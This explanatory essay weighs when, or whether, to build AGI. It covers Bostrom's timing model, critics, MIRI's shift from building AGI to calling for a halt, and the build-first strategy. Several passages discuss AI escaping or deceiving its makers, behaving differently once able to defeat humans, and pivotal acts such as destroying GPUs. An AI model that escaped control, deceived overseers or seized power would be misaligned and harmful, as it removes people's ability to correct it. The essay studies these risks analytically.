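In his 2026 paper, Bostrom calculates how long existing people should be willing to wait. He first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left without superintelligence. Bostrom supposes that if people survive the launch, everyone's yearly chance of dying falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 more years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%.

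That figure comes mostly from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to each life, for example because ageing proved very hard to reverse, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

The choice is rarely between now and never, though, since waiting gives researchers time to reduce the danger. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. A better surgeon may become available next year, but the patient may not live that long. His formula for the best waiting time is

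*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

Here *p*₀ is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, and *r* measures how fast safety research reduces that chance. The yearly risk of death is *m*₀ before a successful launch and *m*₁ afterwards.

Suppose the initial danger is 20% and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining danger each year. Then *r* is −ln(0.9), or 0.105. The yearly risk of death is 1/40 = 0.025 before the launch and 1/1,400 = 0.0007 after it. The expression in square brackets is 0.2 × 0.130 / 0.0243, or about 1.07. Its natural logarithm is 0.071, and dividing by 0.105 gives the best waiting time, 0.67 years, or about eight months.

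The same model gives the results of waiting for other lengths of time:

| Launch date | Chance that the launch kills everyone | Expected years left for a person alive now |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 20% | 1,120 |
| After 8 months | 18.6% | 1,121 |
| After 10 years | 7.0% | 1,023 |
| After 40 years | 0.3% | 539 |
| Never | 0% | 40 |

The best delay, eight months, would add less than one year to an expected lifespan of more than a thousand years compared with an immediate launch, so the exact figure hardly matters. A ten-year delay would shorten the average person's expected lifespan by about a hundred years, because 22% of people now alive would die before the launch. With a 40-year delay, 63% would die before it.

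Someone who accepts *Astronomical Waste* would see in the same table a case for a much longer delay. Waiting ten years raises the chance of surviving the launch from 80% to 93%, and waiting forty raises it to 99.7%. Losing those decades matters little if the future lasts a billion years. People who agree on every number in the table can still disagree about whether to wait eight months or forty years, depending on whether they count people who don't exist yet.

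On either view, never building AGI turns out badly here, because existing people lose a thousand years each and the larger future doesn't happen. But in the model, never launching is the best choice if the danger starts at 99% and safety research makes no progress. If the danger starts at 95% and research makes the same 10% yearly progress as before, the best choice is to wait about 15 and a half years.

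Three other assumptions change the best delay in the 20% example but keep it under three years. If people care 3% less about each successive year, it rises from eight months to 2.6 years. If life after AGI would also be twice as good, it drops to zero. Bostrom then adds that most people would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, which brings the best delay to 1.1 years.

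Age makes more difference. Under the original assumptions, a person with 60 years left would do best to wait about four years, and someone with ten years left would do best not to wait at all. Comparing averages also leaves out fairness. According to a footnote, the danger can stand for the expected fraction of people who die, so the first calculation treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97% of people. Few would find those equally acceptable, especially if the 97% hadn't agreed to it. The life-expectancy test can therefore show when people would live longer on average without showing that anyone ought to take the gamble.

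Some calculations of this kind give lower numbers. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Binder also warned that it would be rational for selfish people who value their own survival to accept a higher risk, so spreading safety techniques might encourage them to gamble.

Bostrom summarises his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to go fastest when researchers can study a finished AGI, so he would build one quickly and then pause for months or a few years before fully deploying it. This advice assumes that the developer can contain the finished system and will have time to study it. Someone who expects an AGI to escape or deceive its makers would want to pause earlier.

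### Objections to the optimal-timing argument

LessWrong readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* mostly criticized its choice of whose interests to count. One commenter compared the person-affecting view to asking what somebody should do if they didn't want to die and didn't care about killing others. By the same reasoning, the commenter added, earlier generations should have bet everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity might have died out long ago.

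The second point has a partial answer. Risking 40 years of life to gain 1,400 is worthwhile only if the chance of success is at least 2.9%, and no medieval elixir offered that. But that threshold is low, and a generation that took a gamble meeting it could still prevent all later generations from existing. Another reader defended the paper's approach by pointing out that most people care mainly about their families and friends, and few try to maximise the number of their distant descendants.

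Another critic complained that the model leaves out much of what people want, such as happy lives for their children or a world they can understand. Bostrom answered that people love their parents too, and an older parent's interests favour an earlier launch. He also said that most users already don't understand how most technology works, and thought AI might explain the world to people better than anyone does now. He offered the person-affecting view as one element of a more complicated view, without claiming it was correct, and the paper explicitly leaves the interests of future generations for later work.

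In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom read the paper as an argument for accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58, so under the model he is among the people with more reason to hurry. His reaction shows that such self-interest may count for little to someone who thinks the danger is high and cares what happens to everyone else.

### Can anyone control a superintelligence?

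Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made an early case for giving up the technology altogether. His 2000 Wired magazine essay, *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, grouped intelligent robots with genetic engineering and nanotechnology. All three might produce things that copy themselves, and a small group could misuse them without the rare materials and large factories that nuclear weapons require. Joy called for "relinquishment", which meant limiting both the development of technologies that are too dangerous and the pursuit of some of the knowledge behind them.

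He wanted to relinquish some technologies other than AI as well, but his concern with computers was machines that could replace humanity, and he did not object to ordinary software. He set no date or test for ending the relinquishment, so his position is close to a permanent ban. But his reason was danger, so someone who agreed with him could change their mind if the danger went away.

Joy was encouraged that countries had given up biological weapons. But the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against them and then ran a huge secret programme to make them. Governments also gave up little of value when they renounced anthrax bombs, while renouncing AGI may mean giving up cures and a great deal of wealth, so it would probably be harder to keep countries in a permanent AGI ban.

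Roman Yampolskiy argues in his 2024 book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* that AGI will remain dangerous. People can't fully follow the reasoning of a system much more intelligent than they are, or predict everything it will do, so he thinks they can't reliably control it. He opposes superintelligence and general systems that could lead to it, but supports narrow tools that solve particular problems. His opposition to ever building AGI therefore depends largely on his claim that it can't be controlled.

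One argument against ever building AGI is that a superintelligence would have to remain safe for as long as it exists, and a single failure could be fatal. If the chance of a fatal failure were one in a thousand each year, the chance of it happening within a thousand years would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Within ten thousand years, it would be almost certain. Stop AI raises a similar worry when it claims that no experiment could prove an AGI safe forever.

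But the yearly risk needn't stay the same. If it started at one in a thousand and halved every ten years, the total risk over all time would be only about 1.4%. Whether it would fall like that is an open question. An aligned superintelligence might help people find its flaws, or it might keep changing in ways that create new ones. Yampolskiy's demand that AGI stay safe forever is fair, but a permanent ban would have to meet the same standard, despite better computers and new governments that never agreed to it.

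Another reply is that people could be safe without being in control. A kind and competent superintelligence might look after them regardless of what anyone ordered. Yampolskiy sees this as a real alternative but dislikes it, since people would be like babies, cared for but not in charge. His argument has now shifted from danger to freedom, so a proof of safety wouldn't answer it.

### Would people still run their own affairs?

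Daniel's objection is also about freedom, and Stop AI shares it. Stop AI's position is the clearest "never" of those discussed here, and it applies to AGI as well as superintelligence.

Ruth might ask what people would lose. Computers have beaten the best human chess players since the 1990s, and people still enjoy chess. Daniel could answer that a chess computer doesn't run the tournament or employ the players. Being second best at thinking worries him mainly because it could lead to people losing control over decisions.

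Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe how this could happen in *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives ordinary people influence even where they can't vote. If AI systems do the work, generate the state's revenue and staff government offices, institutions lose a major reason to serve people. Each replacement could be cheap and sensible on its own. The losses of influence could also reinforce one another, for instance if companies that no longer need workers use their wealth to shape laws.

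In this scenario, people as a whole could lose the ability to change course even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked. Solving alignment in the narrow sense of making an AI obey wouldn't prevent that. This is a serious problem for anyone who, like Ruth, would go ahead with AGI once researchers could predict an AI's goals.

One reply is that people with obedient superintelligent advisers would notice what was happening and vote to stop it. Another is that ownership could replace work as a source of influence, if everyone held a share of the new wealth. But people would have to secure either protection while they still had bargaining power. Kulveit and his co-authors ask for ways to measure and resist the loss of human influence, but they don't conclude that nobody should ever build AGI. Their argument makes the conditions for safety more demanding, and it supports never building AGI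 only for someone who believes that no institutions could meet those conditions.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, wants to build other kinds of AI instead of AGI. In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, he objects to systems that combine high intelligence, broad generality and the ability to act on their own. He would allow powerful AI that lacks at least one of these, such as a system that is brilliant at designing drugs but can't do much else. He calls for closing "the gates" to AGI and superintelligence, a halt that would be indefinite but not necessarily permanent.

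If tools of this kind could cure most diseases, the timing argument would lose much of its urgency. In the earlier example, with a 20% danger and 10% yearly progress, raising the average remaining lifespan from 40 years to 200 would increase the best delay from eight months to more than 15 years. Bostrom similarly argues that a breakthrough against ageing would make long postponements much less harmful. By his reckoning, it wouldn't support a permanent ban, because a superintelligence could still offer longer and better lives later.

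One objection to Aguirre is that the three properties may be hard to keep apart. Users want systems that can complete whole projects, and programmers can often turn a capable model into an agent by letting it act in a loop. A halt with no end date could also become permanent without anyone choosing that. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps deciding to enter the cold water later. Each generation of healthy, middle-aged officials might prefer to wait a few more decades, and so might the generation that replaces it. He thinks competition would normally prevent this, but a single world authority could keep postponing indefinitely.

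### May anyone build AGI without everyone's consent?

Bostrom's heart patient gets to decide whether to have the operation, but *AGI deployment as an act of aggression*, a 2023 LessWrong post, describes a patient who doesn't. Someone grabs a short-sighted person in a dark alley, drugs them and performs laser eye surgery. Even if the operation succeeded, the victim would have a reason to be furious, because somebody else chose to take the risk with their body.

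The post applies this first to extinction. A company that builds AGI risks the lives of everyone on Earth, including people who have never heard of AI, and it would probably benefit more than they would if AGI went well. This part of the argument would no longer apply if AGI were really safe.

The post's next argument doesn't depend on AGI being dangerous. An aligned AGI would give enormous power to somebody's values, and those might belong to a dictator, a company's committee, a well-meaning ideologue, or a decent person with blind spots. Many people oppose ending work, and some would oppose ending death. The author asks the reader to imagine standing beside a button that launches an aligned AGI while all eight billion people on Earth file past, hear what the AGI will do, and get a chance to shoot the reader. The author doubts the reader would survive the first hundred people. If each person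 had a 1% chance of shooting, the reader would have a 37% chance of surviving a hundred people and almost no chance of surviving a thousand.

The author fears that governments would think the same way. A state that expected a rival's aligned AGI to overturn its way of life might bomb the data centres first, so the attempt could start a war even if the technology worked perfectly. One commenter replied that the basic argument would also have condemned industrialisation, which transformed everyone's life without their consent and did a great deal of good. Competing companies could also sell AGI that does what each customer wants, so AGI needn't impose a single set of values. The author answered that a factory owner or a general still depends on people who can refuse, while an army of perfectly obedient AGIs couldn't mutiny.

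That is a good reason to treat AGI differently from the steam engine. But requiring everyone's agreement would give each of eight billion people a veto, and hardly any policy could pass. Even a permanent ban would fail, because someone dying of cancer who wants AGI hasn't consented to it. The post concedes that nobody can hold a world referendum on every invention. A workable requirement would be broad public support and some protection for those who lose, and AGI could in principle meet it.

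The post's conclusion is more modest than its title. It says "we should just not build AGI" and should instead make specialised tools that leave people to set the goals. It argues against AGI that acts on its own, with or without superintelligence. It says a peaceful, shared path to aligned AGI isn't hopeless, but that society is nowhere near ready and "perhaps we may never be". The consent argument therefore supports a halt until people agree, though they may never do so.

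### Why prominent rationalists say "eventually"

Few rationalists in the small polls supported "never", and their best-known pessimists don't seem to support it either. Bostrom reads Yudkowsky and Soares as favouring superintelligence after a very long delay, perhaps with genetically enhanced geniuses to guide the work. Malo Bourgon similarly hopes that people will build it at some point. A few leaders can't speak for all rationalists, but they are the ones outsiders most often think oppose AGI altogether.

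Their position makes sense because MIRI's case for a halt is about present methods and might not apply to better ones. Many rationalists also see ageing as a disease that medicine should cure, and they tend to value future people's lives as much as their own. People with those values have strong reasons to wait until AGI is safe and to want it built then.

Daniel still disagrees with them about why human control matters. A wiser and trustworthy adviser could one day weaken the case for it if people should govern themselves because they know their own interests best. But if self-government is valuable in itself, neither medicine nor safety research will change his mind. Ruth can respect his position and still think it unfair to the people who will die waiting. She has less of an answer to *Gradual Disempowerment*, which gives her a reason to ask for both a theory of AI goals and an explanation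 of how ordinary people would keep their power once nobody needed their work before she agrees to go ahead.

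## Why did Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute move from building AGI to calling for a halt?

Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 to bring about superintelligence as soon as possible, but the institute now asks governments to stop the development of superintelligence. It still wants one eventually, but has changed its mind about whether a superintelligence would be good by default, who could build a safe one, and how long that would take.

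### A machine that wants to be good

Yudkowsky started the institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it was renamed MIRI in 2013. In a January 2024 strategy update, MIRI recalled that its founders had assumed greater intelligence brings greater morality. If that were true, nobody would need to solve alignment, and building AGI quickly would be the kindest thing to do.

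Yudkowsky dropped the assumption once he looked into the problem. MIRI dates its change of focus to about 2003, but in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) wrote that he had made a "huge philosophical blunder" about morality at sixteen and didn't acknowledge the problem until he was twenty, around the time the institute began. By June 2001 he had published a near-book-length design for an AI whose goodness wouldn't be left to chance.

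In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) proposed building a "seed AI", a program that improves its own code and might come to far exceed human intelligence. He called an AI Friendly if its actions would benefit people and not harm them. He thought it unsafe to assume that people could restrain a mind much smarter than their own, so the AI needed the goal of staying Friendly while it rewrote itself. He also rejected fixed rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, because the programmers might choose the wrong ones. The AI would instead treat what its programmers told it about goodness as evidence that could be wrong.

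Yudkowsky guessed that such an AI would become something like an operating system for the solar system. It would offer everyone one six-billionth of the available resources, let people stay on Earth as ordinary humans if they preferred, and step in when someone tried to torture or attack someone else. He added that this was only his opinion, and that the programmers had no right to decide it.

### The case against a halt in 2001

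*Creating Friendly AI* also has a chapter on policy, which argues against the position Yudkowsky now holds. The year before, Bill Joy had called for people to relinquish dangerous technologies. Yudkowsky answered that humanity wasn't united enough to do so. Even if the United States and most other countries banned AI, computers would keep getting cheaper, and AI would come within reach of countries outside the ban, then of small factions, and finally of a lone hacker. He said that anyone who thought the whole world could give up computing should first test the idea by trying to eliminate nuclear weapons.

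Yudkowsky also expected a failed ban to do harm, because it would stop careful researchers from sharing their work and give the lead to people who cared less about Friendliness. He thought regulation was little better, since a committee would probably demand something unworkable, such as unbreakable Asimov laws.

He illustrated the choice with invented numbers. One policy offers a 5% chance of escaping the danger altogether and a 95% chance of facing a 90% risk of existential catastrophe. Another carries a definite 20% risk. He thought people tend to prefer the first because it lets them hope for no risk at all. But its total risk is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%, so they should choose the second.

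The build-first strategy depends on the careful builder's risk being low. Yudkowsky thought it could be, because he predicted that making an AI Friendly would take at most a tenth as much programming effort as the rest of the AI, so a careful project would lose little time to a careless one. He was less hopeful about scenarios with a hundred leading projects, or with computers so powerful that people could create AI by brute force.

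### Asking what humanity would want

By 2004 Yudkowsky had proposed that the AI, once built, should carry out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, which he defined in part as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster". He explained volition with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, when it is actually in box B. In an obvious sense Fred wants box B, and a helpful friend who knew where the diamond was wouldn't just hand him the empty box.

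The AI would make the same kind of correction for everybody, on much harder questions. It would predict what people would want if they knew the relevant facts, had longer to think, had become more like the people they hope to be, and had worked things out together. Then it would look for agreement among those wishes. A strong, settled preference among 10% of people could outweigh a weak, confused one among 60%. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. If the predictions were too chaotic to use, the AI was supposed to fail visibly and safely.

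Yudkowsky was revising these rules as he wrote, and he meant the system to be a starting point. People's extrapolated wishes might favour replacing it with a different AI, a legislature or nothing at all. He considered the programmers "ordinary shmucks" who deserved no more say than anyone else, and he designed the proposal partly to stop them from imposing their own values.

That partly answers the worry about whose values an aligned AGI would serve, but not the worry about consent. The builders would still launch it without asking anyone else, whose only say would be a machine's prediction of what they would want after a lot of reflection. Someone like Daniel, who wants people to run their own affairs, could reasonably object that nobody chose the predicted version of him to represent him.

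The essay also shows that Yudkowsky still expected a race. He wanted to set a superintelligence in motion before anyone else "throws something together" that could improve itself but had no stable purpose. An AI trained to make people smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces, and he thought avoiding that sort of disaster was harder than deciding what a Friendly AI ought to do.

From about 2006 to 2012 the institute put most of its effort into building communities that could work on such problems, including the rationalists. In 2013 it weakened its commitment to building AI, rewriting its mission so that it would create a smarter-than-human AI itself only "as necessary". It spent the next few years on the mathematics of how an ideal reasoner would think and make decisions.

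### One job for a minimal AGI

Senior staff had come to think that AGI would probably arrive sooner than they had believed, according to MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017). A machine that had to work out the wishes of all humanity was a lot to get right on a first attempt. In a fundraising post that November, MIRI (2017) described a more modest route to a good future. It reasoned backwards from the outcome it wanted to the research it could do that year:

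1. The aim is the best possible long-run future. Nobody yet knows what that would be, and anyone who rushed to impose their own idea of it would probably make catastrophic mistakes.
2. People therefore need a long, stable period in which to improve their judgement and solve alignment fully.
3. That period can't begin while AGI might destroy everyone within decades, so somebody must first end what MIRI calls the "acute risk period".
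4. Ending it takes some new and powerful technology.
5. The likeliest way to get the technology in time is to have an early AGI develop it, by carrying out a small set of definite scientific and engineering tasks.
6. That AGI has to be aligned. It should also have the fewest abilities that will do the job, because each extra ability makes alignment harder.
7. Its developers need enough of a lead over their rivals to spend time on safety, and they need to understand how every part of the system does its thinking.
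8. They can understand it that well only if they choose a suitable kind of AI from the start, since most kinds would take years to align afterwards.

MIRI's researchers called such a use of the first aligned AGI a pivotal act. Yudkowsky's usual example was an AGI that designs tiny machines to destroy the world's GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. He used it to illustrate the scale required and said it wasn't what he would actually do. An AGI could do something like this without knowing what humanity ultimately wants. It would need to be extremely good at engineering, avoid killing anybody, and stop when it had finished.

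In this plan, the minimal AGI leaves the long-run future undecided and gives people time to think about it. The 2004 plan, coherent extrapolated volition, hands that future to a machine that is supposed to know people's wishes better than they do. Ruth could prefer the minimal AGI for that reason, though she would want to know who gave the developers permission.

Some readers took the eight steps for a plan to build AGI at MIRI. *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, a follow-up to the fundraising post, explained that the steps described the most plausible way for events to go well, and that MIRI was "not trying to develop AGI". MIRI meant its own research to help with the eighth step. The builder would be somebody else, with good security, trustworthy leaders, a commitment to the common good and plenty of money. MIRI didn't believe any existing project met all its requirements.

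### Should anyone plan a pivotal act?

Andrew Critch (2022), a former MIRI researcher, made the most prominent criticism of the idea in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*. He knew some people close to the rationalists who argued, sometimes in jest, that the best or only way to reduce the danger was for one team with an aligned AGI to forcibly shut down every other AGI project. He thought this intention would harm an organisation that held it, even without violence, and that the arguments for it were mistaken anyway. He was glad that the successful laboratories didn't seem to hold it.

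A laboratory's plan to use its first AGI to disable its competitors could do damage long before anyone had an AGI. The plan is supposed to end race dynamics, but it could easily make them worse. If the laboratory made the plan known, its competitors would have a reason to build AGI first, and a government that heard of it would have a reason to seize the laboratory. If the laboratory kept the plan secret, its own staff and partners would have good grounds for distrust when they found out.

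Critch proposed a pivotal process as an alternative in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. He accepted that humanity might need to change course sharply, but suggested that many people and institutions could bring this about through separate acts. He admitted that coordinating them would take more effort, but nobody would have to take such an extreme risk alone.

One defender of pivotal acts welcomed the new idea and objected only to what he saw as an attempt to make pivotal acts socially unacceptable. He thought people should be able to discuss whether a single act is necessary, even if it sounds alarming. Another participant answered that the phrase "pivotal act" does some harm because it draws attention to sudden, dramatic interventions and away from gradual ones.

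The defender has a point, since a sinister plan can still be the only one that works. Whether this one is depends on whether governments and companies would cooperate in anything slower, and in 2022 Yudkowsky didn't expect them to. But Critch's objection applies even if they can't be relied on. If a laboratory's intention to act alone makes everyone else more reckless, that harm has to be weighed against the plan's small chance of success.

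### Why the old plan lost its supporters

By the time Critch wrote, the institute had already lost much of its confidence that anyone could build the minimal AGI. In 2017 it had begun a largely private research programme to find a new foundation for AI. It hoped to find a practical way to build AI whose thinking people could follow from the beginning. Developers instead train modern systems by gradient descent, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts a network's internal numbers to reduce its errors, and nobody fully understands why the resulting systems work.

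MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported that this programme had "largely failed". Nate Soares, who then ran the institute, wasn't sure whether to blame his team's approach, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Progress had also been slow, and AGI seemed close enough that slow progress was little better than none, so the team preferred to look for something more promising. Some researchers left, and others tried to rescue the work. MIRI's leaders remained pessimistic about most of the other alignment proposals they had seen.

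Soares's admission makes the result less informative, because if the team went about the work badly, its failure is weak evidence about whether better-organised researchers could succeed. The update also didn't call for a halt. In December 2020, MIRI was still looking for a technical path to safe AGI.

In June 2022, Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, which explained why he no longer saw a workable plan for building AGI safely. The essay still held that somebody needed to perform a "pivotal act" that would stop everyone else from building AGI. But it argued that any AI powerful enough to do this would also be powerful enough to kill everyone if its goals were wrong. Giving the AI only the abilities it needs for the act doesn't help if those abilities are already lethal.

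The developers would also have to get it right the first time. They could test the system while it was weak, but it might behave differently once it was powerful enough to defeat humans, and researchers couldn't understand its reasoning well enough to find out in advance. In most sciences people learn by failing and trying again, but they couldn't do that here because the first serious failure would kill everyone.

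This reverses Yudkowsky's 2001 prediction that Friendliness would be the smaller part of the work, and it also reverses the result of his arithmetic. In the invented example, the careful project was a better bet than a 5% hope of escaping the danger because it carried only a 20% risk. If that risk rises above 85.5% and nothing else changes, the 5% hope becomes the better bet. So a person who thinks that even the most careful builder would almost certainly kill everyone should prefer to try for a halt, even though it will probably fail.

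*AGI Ruin* repeated the old claim that people can't simply decide not to build AGI, since GPUs were everywhere and researchers kept publishing better algorithms, and it didn't call for a halt. So the institute's loss of faith in alignment explains why it gave up its old plan, but not why it adopted a new one within a year.

### The turn to governments

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March. MIRI wrote in its 2024 update that these models were more impressive than some of its staff had expected, and made it seem more plausible that people could build a deadly AGI with few or no further advances in algorithms. In a poll of most of its researchers that autumn, the median estimate was that AGI would arrive in nine years.

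In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful models for six months. Yudkowsky didn't sign because he thought the request far too small. His article for TIME, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down*, called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Countries would track GPU sales and enforce the moratorium against everyone, including countries that hadn't agreed to it. He wrote that they should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

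Many readers remembered only the sentence about the airstrike. Its wording made it easy to miss that Yudkowsky was asking states to enforce a treaty, not suggesting that private citizens attack anything. A MIRI employee who had helped edit the draft later called the wording a mistake.

The article was nevertheless TIME's most visited page for a week, and MIRI was pleasantly surprised by how sensibly many non-specialists reacted to it. The heads of the leading laboratories then signed a one-sentence warning about extinction. Later that year Malo Bourgon, by then MIRI's chief executive, attended a US Senate forum that Chuck Schumer opened by asking everyone for their probability of doom, which nobody at MIRI would have predicted in January.

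MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explained that the institute now put policy and public communication ahead of research because staff had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful about an agreement between governments to "hit the brakes" for a very long time. A communications strategy published soon afterwards stated the aim of persuading the major powers to shut down frontier AI development. By December, MIRI (2024) considered an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" without an international suspension.

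In its January update, the institute admitted that such policy efforts seem very unlikely to succeed, but defended them because every other plan it knows of seems worse. Its fallback is the "off switch", which would at least let governments halt AI development quickly if they changed their minds after a smaller disaster. The institute has since also drafted a treaty.

Not everyone at MIRI agreed with the change. Lisa Thiergart added a dissent to the update. She thought the institute was best at research, and would achieve more over the next one to three years by giving regulators, scientific advisers and laboratories better technical evidence than by making philosophical arguments to the public. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum wondered whether an organisation built for basic research could affect policy at all. Yudkowsky's 2001 objection is also still fair, since governments have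 not given up nuclear weapons and computers keep getting cheaper. MIRI answers that the most capable models still need large numbers of specialised chips, which governments can find and monitor. That answer is less convincing if researchers learn to train dangerous systems with much less hardware.

### What changed and what stayed the same

Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, has changed its view of who should act and when. In 2004 Yudkowsky pictured his own project building AGI first, and in 2017 MIRI hoped that some other, adequate project would. It now wants governments to "halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI" until people understand such AI far better and can keep it out of malicious or careless hands. Yudkowsky and Soares think that even then alignment should be left to people with enhanced intelligence, not attempted by today's humans.

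MIRI still accepts the third step of its 2017 reasoning, which is to end the acute risk period and then give humanity a long time to think. But it now hopes to end that period with a treaty instead of an AGI. This is close to Critch's recommendation that many institutions change course together. MIRI reached its position for different reasons, mainly because it stopped believing that anyone could build an AGI to end the period in a single act.

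The institute still wants humanity to develop superintelligence eventually. In a footnote to the 2024 update that announced its turn to policy, it wrote that it would be "an enormous tragedy if humanity never developed artificial superintelligence". Rob Bensinger, who handled much of the institute's public communication, once wrote that its leaders thought never building AGI would be the worst catastrophe in history.

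The footnote also mentions that regulators may struggle to tell when it has become safe to go ahead, a problem MIRI hasn't solved.

### The book and its rationalist critics

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Soares published in September 2025, brought the argument of *AGI Ruin* to the general public. It compares training an AI to natural selection, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar was nourishing. People then invented sweeteners with no nourishment. The book argues that a trained AI may similarly come to want things its makers never intended and couldn't have guessed.

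Rationalists and their allies mostly took the danger seriously but disputed the certainty in the book's title. Clara Collier, the editor of Asterisk, complained in her review, *More Was Possible*, that the book depends on a sudden jump in AI's abilities without properly arguing for one. If systems improve gradually, researchers can study many slightly weaker ones before anyone builds one that could take over. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, made a similar complaint and thought the book's comparison of AI training with evolution was too loose. Developers can look for bad behaviour and train against it, but evolution had no such way to correct people when they went wrong.

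The book's defenders replied that gradual progress doesn't remove the problem, because there will still be a first system that could defeat humanity, and the methods that worked on its predecessors will have to work on it too. That's true, but how likely those methods are to fail depends on how much that system differs from earlier ones. Earlier tests are good evidence if it closely resembles the last harmless system, but they may be almost worthless if having the power to win changes how it behaves. Yudkowsky and Soares expect such a change, and it's hard to test safely whether they're right.

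An older criticism also applies to the book. *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us*, a LessWrong post from 2024, calls the institute's basic account of the risk "highly compelling" but finds no justification for its near-certainty. Experienced researchers such as Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah have considered the same arguments and reached much lower estimates of the risk. The post argues that when capable people disagree this widely and confidently, the most likely explanation is that nobody understands the problem very well yet. It also suggests an easier target than the one Yudkowsky started with. Developers will probably build an AGI that follows instructions, so they could correct it as it grew and wouldn't have to specify human values in advance. A reader replied that this helps much less than it seems, because an AGI able to give real help with alignment would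 already be intelligent enough to be dangerous.

MIRI's record is a reason for some caution about its confidence. The institute was sure in 2000 that superintelligence would be good, and its own founder found out that this was wrong. In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), a MIRI employee told a sceptical donor that an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing, and called the book a "slam dunk". But MIRI has also publicly abandoned its founding purpose and its largest research programme, so it is hard to accuse it of never changing its mind.

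How much the certainty matters depends on the alternatives. In Yudkowsky's numbers from 2001, the risk is 20% with a careful builder and 90% with a careless one. Someone who accepts those numbers should attempt a halt only if it has better than a 78% chance of working. Someone who thinks the careful builder's risk is 90% too should attempt a halt even if it has hardly any chance of working.

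## How is building AGI first supposed to reduce the danger?

The build-first strategy can look paradoxical, because its supporters are trying to build the thing they fear. Their argument has four premises:

1. Somebody will build AGI soon, even if everyone who fears it refuses to take part.
2. Developers differ in how careful they are, and a careful one is less likely to cause an existential catastrophe.
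3. The first developer will have unusual influence over what happens afterwards.
4. Careful people can reach the front without making the race much more dangerous.

If all four premises are true, careful people should try to build AGI first. The argument fails without the fourth, because a careful developer could leave the world worse off if its lead frightened everyone else into hurrying.

Opponents reject different premises. People who think governments could agree on a halt reject the first. MIRI mostly rejects the second, because it expects even a careful developer using present methods to kill everyone. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also rejects the second, arguing that Anthropic is much like any other frontier laboratory. Someone who expects slow, steady progress might reject the third, because the first developer would have several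 rivals only weeks behind. Ruth rejects the fourth because she worries that Mei's laboratory will intensify the race. Daniel could accept all four and still refuse to help.

### Would AGI arrive anyway?

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, has defended the strategy at length. He now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, so he isn't a neutral judge, as he admits. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in July 2025, he said he thought progress would slow only slightly if everyone who shares his fears stayed away from AI companies. He thinks the investment and much of the talent would go to the many other people who don't believe in the danger or don't mind it. He expects Anthropic's rivals would be delighted if it dropped out.

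Karnofsky therefore rejects the common view that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but each does better by going ahead. He accepts that if it were one, joining the race could make him part of the problem. But he thinks most of his competitors want to race. He compares his position to being surrounded by tigers in the wilderness, where fighting back doesn't betray anyone. He would still like AI to slow down, and says the world would probably pause if everybody thought as he does. Mei would agree with nearly all of this.

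The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that the argument was weaker in the past. In 2019 the main competitors were OpenAI and DeepMind, and Anthropic followed in 2021. The leaders of all three were more worried about AGI than many later entrants. Karnofsky accepted that a mass refusal would have achieved more ten years ago, but thought the effect would still have been moderate and that people would have done little with the extra time.

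His argument about a single company leaving a crowded race today is fairly convincing. It is weaker as a defence of founding the early companies, because some later competitors may have entered only after those companies showed that AGI might be within reach.

### What a careful laboratory could do at the front

The most direct benefit of being first is time to work on alignment. Karnofsky (2023), in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction*, imagines a careful laboratory that builds AI of roughly human ability several months before anyone else. It could spend those months running huge numbers of copies as alignment researchers. If each copy did as much as one person, ten million of them would do 2.5 million years of work in three months. If alignment turned out to be too hard, the copies could gather evidence of the danger to show everyone else.

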